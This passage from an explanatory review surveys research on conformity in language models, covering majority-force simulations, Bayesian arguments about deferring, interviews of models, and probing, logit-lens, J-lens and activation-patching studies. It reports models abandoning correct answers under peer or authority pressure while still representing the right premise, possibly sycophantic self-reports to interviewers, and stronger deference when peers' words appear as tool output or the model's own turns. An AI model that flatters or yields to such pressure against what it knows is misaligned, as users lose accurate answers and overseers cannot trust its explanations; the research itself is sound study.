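where $P(m)$ is the probability of choosing the first letter, $m$ is the share of agents supporting it minus the share supporting the other, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the others. At zero, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If 60 per cent of the others support the first letter, $m$ is 0.2, and an agent with a $\beta$ of 1 chooses that letter about 60 per cent of the time. With a $\beta$ of 2 it does so 69 per cent of the time, so a small lead tends to grow. Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The force usually weakened in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes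 practically unattainable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

No option was correct, so a greater chance of being right can't explain why these agents followed the majority. Their conformity wasn't necessarily normative either, because the list of letters was the only thing in the prompt that distinguished the options, and a program trained to continue text may simply favour the more common letter. The agents wrote no reasoning, so a majority can evidently change an answer without any chain of thought. Models don't necessarily rely on this direct route when they do reason.

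### When deferring is good reasoning

Where there is a correct answer, switching to the majority's wrong one can still be the sensible choice. Suppose that a question has two options, equally likely to be correct, and that a model is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. Three peers, each right 70 per cent of the time, all disagree with it. Either the model is right and all three peers are wrong, or the reverse. If all four make their mistakes independently, the probabilities of these two outcomes are

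$$\text{model right, peers wrong: } 0.8 \times 0.3^3 = 0.0216$$

$$\text{model wrong, peers right: } 0.2 \times 0.7^3 = 0.0686$$

and the model's chance of being right, given the disagreement, is

$$\frac{0.0216}{0.0216 + 0.0686} \approx 0.24$$

The model should therefore switch, even though it is more reliable than any single peer. It would have to be right more than about 93 per cent of the time to justify keeping its answer. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that less confident models conform more, as a good reasoner also would.

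Now suppose that only one peer worked out the answer and the other two copied it. The three replies then count as one, and the model's chance of being right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

so it should keep its answer. The prompt could be identical in both cases, three lines with the same letter. Peers that are copies of the same model, or that learned from much the same text, probably fall somewhere in between, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

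Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when there are more options, because mistaken peers would seldom pick the same wrong one. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the model's chance of being right falls to about 3 per cent. Many conformity experiments use at least four options and six or seven unanimous peers. The experimenters write the peers' wrong replies, but the model does not have this information, so a high conformity rate may reflect reasonable reliance on the peers.

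How much models conform seems to depend on who the peers are. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions after stating that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The models had to reply with one word. On a reading-comprehension test, they followed nine experts who gave a wrong answer 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent for nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

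Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far peers shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97 towards their answer, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. In the calculation above, each independent peer who is right 70 per cent of the time shifts the log-odds by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so nine shift them by 7.6. The measured shifts are therefore roughly what we would expect if the model took each expert to be right 71 per cent of the time, each language model 60 per cent and each friend 56 per cent. These estimates are plausible, but a learned habit of deferring to anything labelled "expert" could produce the same numbers.

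In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told nine models how reliable each source was. Each model received one clue of its own and the decisions of one to three advisers, reasoned step by step, and then decided. They estimated how heavily the models weighed each source, with 1 being the weight its reliability justified. When every source was right about two thirds of the time, the advisers' weight was about 0.66, and at 70 per cent it was 0.71, so the models deferred less than they should have. At 55 per cent, the advisers' weight rose to about 1.55, while the weight of the model's own clue was 0.81. Human and AI advisers had nearly equal weight throughout, which suggests that labels matter less once the prompt states how reliable each source is.

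Zhong and colleagues interpret the excess weight given to sources with 55 per cent reliability as a sign of something like normative influence. This is possible, but the only scenario with such unreliable sources was also the only legal one (the other two concerned medicine and investment), so reliability and subject varied together. A model could also overrate weak evidence by mistake, without any tendency to seek approval.

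The effect of a dissenter also looks more like counting evidence than like fear of standing out. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, with seven scripted peers who gave only the letter of their answer. Each model first answered alone, then answered the questions it had got right again in a new conversation with the peers. When the models answered without reasoning, they adopted the peers' wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of cases. The rate was almost the same, 14.1 per cent, when one of the seven peers gave the correct answer, whereas a single ally had cut the errors of Asch's subjects by three quarters. This fits vote counting, since one ally still leaves six peers against one. Models of up to 14 billion parameters mostly kept the wrong answer until the allies approached a majority, though larger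 models conformed a little less with each added ally.

In the same study, Soffer and colleagues also told the models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers as Blue or Green. The models followed a unanimous Blue majority in 16.4 per cent of cases and a unanimous Green one in 4.2 per cent. Treating the peers' answers as evidence cannot explain this difference, because the colours gave no information about the peers' accuracy.

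### What a drop in conformity shows about reasoning

Soffer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an instruction to explain the reasoning before answering, and conformity to the unlabelled majority fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Asking for a chain of thought therefore changed some answers. But an average rate doesn't show which questions the remaining switches came from, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning caused them.

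Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the majority's answer on 133 of them without reasoning and on 67 with it. Reasoning may have prevented 66 of the original switches and left the other 67 in place. Or it may have prevented 110, left 23 in place and caused 44 new ones, in which case 44 of the 67 switches made with reasoning would not have happened without it. Comparing the two runs question by question would distinguish these cases. It wouldn't identify the cause of a switch that occurs in both runs, because the reasoning and a more direct response to the majority may each be able to produce the switch without the other.

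The difference between the conformity rates with and without reasoning doesn't give the indirect effect either. Answering without reasoning measures a controlled direct effect. To measure the natural direct effect, the model would have to answer with the majority present, using the reasoning it would have written without one, and neither condition supplies that reasoning.

The simplest of several possible reasons why reasoning helps a model resist the majority is that the model solves the problem better. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning also raised accuracy when no peers were present, and that each model conformed most on the tasks it was likely to find hardest. A model that works through the question again has more evidence of its own to weigh against the seven letters its peers gave as answers. On this account, reasoning influences the answers that stay correct. When a model still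 switches, its reasoning may have been too weak to matter or may have adopted the majority's conclusion.

Qu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the first round's reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model could reread it and stick to its conclusion, sound or not. When their models reasoned in both rounds, harmful switches under a unanimous wrong majority fell from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent. (These figures include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".) But the models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when all six peers were right. If this explanation is right, the written reasoning does affect the final answer, but mainly by tying the model to what it said earlier. They did not test this by deleting the first-round reasoning. The explanation cannot account for the drop that Soffer and colleagues found, since their models saw the peers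 in a fresh conversation without any earlier reasoning.

The lower rate of harmful switches therefore does not prove better judgement, because a model that ignored its peers would have a conformity rate of nearly zero but would also miss all their corrections.

### Asking models why they switched

Weng and colleagues took the more direct approach of interviewing the models, much as Asch interviewed his subjects. In 514 cases that they classed as conformity, they asked the model why it had chosen its answer, what it thought of the others' answers, and what it would choose if asked again. They then sorted the replies by whether the model said the others had influenced it and whether it would change its answer.

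| | Admitted, would change | Admitted, would not change | Denied, would change | Denied, would not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 129 | 31 | 22 | 72 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1 | 6 | 31 | 222 |

Llama3-70B admitted being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, or 63 per cent, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260, or 3 per cent. Qwen2-72B was nevertheless easier to influence in the simplest misleading version of BenchForm, where it lost 28.9 per cent of its correct answers and Llama3-70B lost 14.7 per cent. The two models seem to differ more in how they talk about influence than in how much they are influenced.

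Some of the denials may well be true. The interviews included cases from the Doubt version, where the model had moved away from its peers' correct answer instead of following it.

An admission is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may only be guessing that its peers influenced it. Anyone could make the same guess from the transcript, which shows the peers' answers followed by the model's own. Asking the model what it thinks of the others' answers and whether it would choose differently also hints that something went wrong, so Llama3-70B's 129 admissions with a change of answer may partly be sycophancy towards the interviewer. Zhong and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study in which GPT-4 explained its choices as Bayesian reasoning. They argue that such explanations probably reflect the scientific writing in its training data rather than its actual motives.

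An admission is informative only if the model makes it more often when it was influenced than when it wasn't. Weng and colleagues interviewed models only about answers that had changed, so we don't know how often Llama3-70B would "admit" to an influence that had made no difference. A researcher could find out by interviewing it about questions where the peers agreed with the answer it had already given alone. If it credited the peers in 63 per cent of those cases too, its admissions would not be evidence of what caused the changed answers.

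Even a reliable report from a model that its peers changed its answer would show only their total effect, which the comparison with and without peers had already established. It would not show whether the influence passed through the model's reasoning. BenchForm's interviews could hardly show this in any case, because Weng and colleagues did not ask for a chain of thought before the answer and collected explanations only afterwards.

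## Reading a model's internal states under majority pressure

Interviewing a model only produces more text. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations just before it gives the majority's answer and check whether its original answer is still represented there. If it is, the model resembles those of Asch's subjects who saw the lines correctly and joined the majority anyway. If it isn't, the majority has changed more than the model's output. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the original answer remains, largely because they look for different things.

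### How probes and the logit lens work

In the Kant example, three peers moved the model from the correct answer, D, to A. The natural place to look is the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer letter. At each layer, the residual stream there is a vector $h$, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe converts this vector into a probability for each letter:

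$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

For each of the four letters, the matrix $W$ has a row of 4,096 weights and $b$ has one constant. To score a letter, the probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight in that letter's row, then adds up the products and the letter's constant. The softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many other questions, records $h$ for each one, and labels it with the correct letter. The researcher then adjusts $W$ and $b$, leaving the model unchanged, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Next, the researcher applies the probe to the Kant question with the peers' message in the prompt. If D gets a high probability while the model answers A, the correct answer is still readable at that layer.

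The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. A transformer normally gets its token scores by rescaling the last layer's vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the vector from a middle layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

A researcher can then follow the scores for "A" and "D" from layer to layer. If D leads at layer 15 and A overtakes it by layer 20, that suggests the peers' message took effect at this position between those layers. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes this assumption as reasonable in late layers but less so in earlier ones. A low score for D at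 layer 5 could therefore just mean that the lens can't decode it there.

A probe avoids this assumption because it learns the format from examples. But it learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be what the researcher intended to measure.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe may succeed by learning the task, even if the model does not represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and used that label wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have encoded these labels, so a probe could only get them right by memorising each word's label.

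A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but objects that a simple lookup table could solve this control task, so it may not resemble a natural task very closely.

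Exam questions seldom repeat, so researchers more often shuffle the labels. They randomly reassign the training labels among the examples, retrain the probe, and test it against the true labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes for correctness on medical questions. The probability that a probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488, where guessing gives 0.5.

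A shuffling test cannot detect that a probe has learned something that merely accompanies the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was facing a deductive, inductive or abductive problem. The probe was right every time and easily passed a shuffling test. But each kind of problem came from its own benchmark, so the probe may have learned to distinguish the benchmarks instead. When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format, but their data can't show whether it detected format or reasoning type. Benchmark and reasoning type coincided perfectly, so removing one would have removed the other too.

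Studies of conformity have a similar problem. When a model answers a question correctly without peers, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained on such runs could learn to detect either one.

### A correct answer that seems to disappear

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied hints from a single authority figure. They gave three open models questions from the US medical licensing exam, each followed by a hint that attributed a wrong answer to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The models answered with a letter, without reasoning first. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Hints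 from less senior people had less effect, although all four recommended the same wrong letter.

Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer from which the hinted letter's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. This was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They say the change occurs in a late layer, but layer 17 is only about halfway through Llama.

Joswin and colleagues also trained probes to identify the correct letter on runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma switched its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the crossover layer. On questions where it kept its answer, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Linear probes and more flexible ones gave similar results. They conclude that the hint erased the model's representation of the correct answer.

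Missing information alone can't explain an accuracy of 0.05, since a probe with no information would be right about a quarter of the time. The probes most likely picked out the hinted letter, as Joswin and colleagues suggest. But a probe that had learned to detect the letter the model was about to give would do the same. The correct answer might still be present in some other form, and the flexible probe can't rule this out because it was trained on the same ambiguous runs. A fairer test would train the probe on runs with hints, including many in which the model had switched its answer, and check whether it could recover the correct letter on new questions.

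Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the hint's effect. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last position in the crossover layer, with and without the physician's hint. They subtracted the activation without the hint from the one with it, then added the difference to the run without the hint. This moved 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted letter. At full strength, the addition recreates the activation from the hinted run, so the result shows that much of the hint's effect has reached the last position by the crossover layer.

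The average of these differences over all questions did no better than a random vector, from which they infer that the models have no general direction for trusting authority. The average may instead have failed because the hints named different letters on different questions, so averaging cancelled the part of each vector that favoured a particular letter.

The models' written reasoning is evidence against erasure. In one example, Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient with ketoacidosis and correctly concluded, both with and without the physician's hint, that the urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate. It chose the option listing these values when there was no hint, but switched to the hinted option, which listed raised bicarbonate, when there was one. Gemma evidently still had the relevant knowledge when given the hint, and its reasoning did not produce its final answer.

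In another example, the reasoning itself changed. Without the hint, Qwen correctly took a baby's caramel-like odour as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. After the hint, it attributed the odour to phenylketonuria, whose treatment matched the hinted option. Single examples can't show how common either pattern is.

### A premise that nobody states

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested majority pressure and also began by trying to read the model's answer letter from its internal states. To check the method, a coordinator told the model to report a given letter regardless of its own answer. The two letters were known to differ, yet the readout ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. A method that misses a known difference can't show whether the model's own answer has changed under pressure, so Ni and Zou looked for a different measure.

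Ni and Zou chose questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, a word that does not appear in the prompt. Ni and Zou call this intermediate fact the bridge. The model first answers alone, and then up to five scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", which is correct for a question with a different bridge. The model then answers again in a few words, without any chain of thought. Ni and Zou checked whether the activations at the position where this second answer begins still favoured "Spain". They used only questions for which the model knew both steps and could combine them, which was 3 to 9 per cent of the dataset.

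To read the bridge they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed as a refinement of the logit lens. A small change to the residual stream in a middle layer also changes the last layer's vectors, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how strongly each number in the last layer responds. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand ordinary prompts, and apply the result before decoding:

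$$J_\ell = E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, $J_\ell$ roughly converts a middle layer's format into the last layer's. Because the average includes effects on later positions, the J-lens can also show words that the model is inclined to produce later.

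Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to read and change unstated intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude models, with good results. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider". Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

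Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, averaged over a set of layers, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means the true bridge was no more readable than the unrelated one, and the maximum is 1. They registered the layers, question types and hypotheses before collecting each model's test data. The table gives the results with three peers and covers only runs in which the model gave in.

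| | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | J-lens, visible | Logit lens, visible | J-lens, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the bridge was clearly readable just before the model gave the majority's answer. Llama's score was also above zero, but too small to matter much. A single peer seldom changed an answer, and adding peers did not always increase the effect. Gemma deferred to three peers 25 per cent of the time, but to five peers only 8 per cent of the time. Peers who named the correct country but gave a wrong capital were generally the least persuasive.

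The Sagrada Familia example is a little misleading, because three of the models never adopted the peers' answer on questions about capitals. Most of the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities, where the activations also favoured the bridge for the peers' answer, more than when a peer merely mentioned that answer. This could be just association, because many bridges would lead to the same answer.

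The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is less secure than the table suggests. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers because the J-lens did better than the logit lens there on other questions. Gemma is a cleaner comparison, since they chose its layers without considering the logit lens. But when they compared ranks directly, without the cut-off at 100, the advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. The logit lens also ranked the true bridge above the unrelated one, but further down the list. With a cut-off at 10, the J-lens scores fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others, so the bridge was seldom among the highest-ranked words.

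A model that has already written "Madrid" could work back from it to "Spain". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the experiment, replacing the earlier answer with a note that the model had submitted one. The bridge was still readable in all four models, including Llama. It was also readable when the model had not answered before, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. So the model can compute the bridge from the question while giving the majority's answer.

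Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often models conformed. Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 89 per cent of questions, up from 8 per cent, which fits Qu and colleagues' suggestion that models stick to their earlier answers when those answers are visible. Llama, however, conformed less often when its earlier answer was hidden.

Ni and Zou also had copies of each model debate without a script. Only Llama produced enough cases of dropping a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, and in those 29 cases the bridge was again readable (0.20). They also tried to recover each model's unspoken vote with the J-lens, but counting these votes was mostly no more accurate than counting the stated answers.

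### Does the original judgement survive?

Joswin and colleagues report that the correct answer is erased, whereas Ni and Zou report that its premise is still there. Both may be right. If a model is going to output B, its activations at the last position must eventually favour B over the other letters, but it need not stop representing "Spain" to answer "Rome". Gemma's reasoning about ketoacidosis shows how a correct premise can coexist with a wrong answer, since it gets the physiology right and still arrives at the wrong letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe, which scored below chance under majority pressure, also concerned answer letters, while Pandey, whom Ni and Zou cite, claims that models know the answer they endorse is wrong.

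But a model can represent a premise without having reached a judgement. If its activations favour "Spain", it has worked out which country the question is about, but it may not have gone on to "Madrid". A student who copies "Rome" from a neighbour could also think of Spain while reading the question. Ni and Zou make a similar distinction when they say their results do not show that the model believes the premise. Even "survive" may be the wrong word, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can compute the bridge again.

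One of the controls suggests that the bridge does not appear automatically whenever a model reads a question. When a coordinator told every model to state a particular wrong answer whatever it believed, the J-lens score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. A model that is told what to write apparently need not work out its own answer. At least in the Qwen and Gemma models, scores were higher under majority pressure than under the coordinator's instruction, which suggests that these models did more to work out their own answers before giving in, although the comparison uses different questions.

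The same control shows that a low score is weak evidence that a model has abandoned the premise. Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer.

### Readable information that a model does not use

A premise may have no influence on the answer even when a probe can read it clearly. Each layer responds to only some directions in the residual stream, so information can pass through the model without any later layer using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model had output the wrong value, but a probe on its last layer could still recover the correct one 73.9 per cent of the time, when no layers remained to use it.

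The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the J-lens showed the language's name whatever the task was. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Reading the activations alone would not have shown which tasks depended on that direction.

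Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features used by a probe for detecting true statements also affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. So a probe can work well while relying partly on features that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

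A probe's failure to decode information from an activation doesn't show that the activation is irrelevant to the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations in image models that count objects changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

Ni and Zou tested whether their models could use the bridge by adding its J-lens direction to the activations of models that had given in. At the best strength, this made the original answer the most likely in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated bridge. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. As a check, they added the direction of the original answer itself, and this restored the answer in 66 to 98 per cent of cases, depending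 on the model.

The Qwen models could evidently still get from "Spain" to "Madrid" when Ni and Zou strengthened the representation of Spain in their activations. This does not show that the weaker representation already there had any influence, and the models did answer "Rome" despite it. Ni and Zou also chose the best strength after seeing the results, and the evidence for Qwen3.6-27B is fairly limited. Their models answered immediately, so we don't know what they would have done with the premise if they had reasoned first. Cox and colleagues have applied probes just before a chain of thought.

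### Do two kinds of conformity look different inside?

Bito and colleagues asked whether informational and normative conformity work differently inside a model. In their vote between an apple and a banana, they prompted the model as a participant in a meeting of 20, gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that a few other participants preferred the other. The model then voted without writing any reasoning. They ran each version of the prompt 120 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

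Each test changed one sentence of the prompt. Saying that everyone would see the vote, rather than that it was secret, increased conformity in all six models except GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Saying that the vote would count in a performance review increased it in five, including GPT-5.1. Saying that the same people would go on working together increased it in four, but Llama-3.1-70B already conformed every time in a named ballot, so its rate could not rise. The fourth change tested informational influence by saying that the other participants had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This increased conformity in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which did not respond to any of the four changes.

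To look inside Llama-3.1-70B, Bito and colleagues took the residual stream just before the vote and calculated what each sentence had changed:

$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}$$

The researchers computed one difference vector between the named and secret ballots and another between informed and uninformed peers. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The cosine was below zero in roughly the first 25 layers and rose sharply in the last five. The researchers cautiously suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms, even though both produce the same vote.

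The vectors might differ only because the sentences do. One sentence is about the secrecy of a ballot and appears in the system prompt, the general instructions at the start. The other is about a room's walls and lighting and comes just before the peers' opinions. Early layers could represent these differences in subject and position even if both sentences later strengthened the same tendency to agree. The comparison also doesn't separate runs in which the model conformed from runs in which it didn't, so the vectors may include much that is unrelated to conformity.

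Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how much wording can affect difference vectors. Noël built them in ten open models for a single concept, whether a prompt looks like a test or ordinary use. Vectors from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wording was the same, but about 0.37 when the wording also changed. Bito and colleagues' early values are lower still, so such rewording may not explain all of the difference. But Noël used smaller models and another concept, and the two sentences in the fruit vote differ in much more than their wording.

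A better comparison would use several versions of each sentence in the same part of the prompt. Wording would be a less likely explanation if two normative sentences on quite different topics produced more similar vectors than a normative and an informational sentence on the same topic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a related design, presenting both evaluations and ordinary requests in formal and casual formats so that a probe could not rely on format to tell evaluations from requests.

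Even then, different vectors might be different inputs to the same mechanism. To show that there are two separate mechanisms, researchers would have to find the part of the model through which a named ballot changes the vote, disable it, and check whether well-informed peers can still change the vote.

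## Replacing internal states to find where a majority changes the answer

If a model answers A because of what its peers said, undoing their influence at the right place inside the model should make it answer D again. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. Unlike a probe or the logit lens, it can show that an activation affects the answer.

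### How activation patching works

For the Kant question, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on the question alone, where it answers D, and save the residual stream at the last position after every layer. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the same question with the peers' message, where it answers A. This is the pressured run.
3. Repeat the pressured run, but at one layer overwrite the vector at the last position with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
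4. Record the new probability of D.
5. Do the same for the other layers, and for many questions.

The restoration fraction expresses the result for layer $\ell$ as a share of the damage that the pressure did:

$$R_\ell = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - P_{\text{pressured}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{pressured}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. If D has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the pressured run and 0.5 after the patch, the fraction is 0.5.

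Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the pressured run into the clean one. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying clean activations into the pressured run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original answer, while the reverse tests whether the clean activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it. The difference matters when causes are redundant. If either of two attention heads can change the answer alone, restoring only one leaves the answer changed, but copying either head's pressured output into the clean run is enough to change it.

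A patch can only trace the difference between the two prompts. The Kant question appears in both, so patching doesn't capture what the model does with the question alone. The peers' message adds a wrong letter, arguments for it, three names and a claim of agreement. A successful patch doesn't show which of these mattered, so researchers also have to vary the message.

### Three peers who agree on a wrong answer

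Kumarappan and Mujoo used 400 humanities questions from MMLU that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. For each question they chose a wrong option and had three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write a short, persuasive argument for it. The prompt named the three models, gave their answers and arguments, and added that all three agreed. It ended with "The correct answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter.

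Llama switched to the peers' answer on 75.75 per cent of the questions. When a single user insisted on the wrong answer instead, it switched on 44 per cent. Padding the user's message to the length of the peers' barely changed this (45.5 per cent), so the extra text doesn't explain the difference.

These percentages are based on the model's activations, not its written answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the typical layer-25 activation for each correct letter in clean runs, and counted a switch when the pressured activation was closer to the wrong letter's than to the correct one's. The measured rate depends heavily on calibration. With four wrong peers, it was 80.25 per cent. When they removed the forced ending and recalibrated, it was 68 per cent, and with five times as many calibration questions it was 49.25 per cent. That last version also counted switches on 38.5 per cent of questions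 when all four peers were right. The large differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

A model that checked the peers' arguments classified 16.6 per cent of them as accidentally arguing for the correct answer. On the 264 questions without such an argument, the switching rate rose to 85.23 per cent.

When the prompt presented the three arguments as anonymous perspectives, Llama switched its answer on 35.75 per cent of questions. Adding the line stating that the peers agreed raised this to 81 per cent. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the assertion of consensus accounts for most of the effect.

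But the line also states the wrong letter outright, while the rest of the anonymous version only argues for it. When the line was replaced with a plain statement that the correct answer is A, which mentions no agreement, the model still switched on 69.75 per cent of questions. Most of the increase may therefore come from naming the answer, and only about 11 points from the claim that everyone agrees. However, the plain statement uses the same words as the end of the prompt, so the model may partly be copying the letter that followed them the first time. With no peers' arguments in the prompt, the model switched on 64 per cent of questions when given the plain statement, compared with 30.25 per cent when given a line saying that three models agreed.

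### Majorities, dissenters and chat roles

Chat software gives each message a role, which marks it as coming from the user, the model itself or an external tool. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the peers' words under each of these roles.

| Switching rate | User's message | Model's own earlier turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong peers, persuasive arguments | 75.75% | 97.75% | 98.00% |
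| Three wrong peers, deliberately weak arguments | 30.25% | 93.00% | 99.75% |
| Two wrong peers, one right | 5.25% | 24.50% | 44.25% |
| Three wrong peers, one right | 12.75% | 60.25% | 76.75% |

When the peers' answers appeared in the user's message, only a unanimous group had much influence. Three wrong peers out of four changed the model's answer on 12.75 per cent of questions, while four out of four changed it on 80.25 per cent. The pattern was similar with five and six peers. When the peers' answers appeared in the model's own turns or a tool's output, a majority of about three quarters was enough to change most answers.

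The high rates in the model's own turns may not reflect conformity, because the prompt presents the peers' words there as the model's own earlier statements, although it also names the peers. A model that sticks to what it seems to have said would give the wrong answer without deferring to anyone. Qu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for models that could reread their first answers.

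One dissenter who argued for the correct answer cut the switching rate from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent, a larger reduction than Asch found with an ally. The dissenter's answer mattered more than its reasoning, since a peer that only said it disagreed and named the correct letter still cut the rate to 13.25 per cent.

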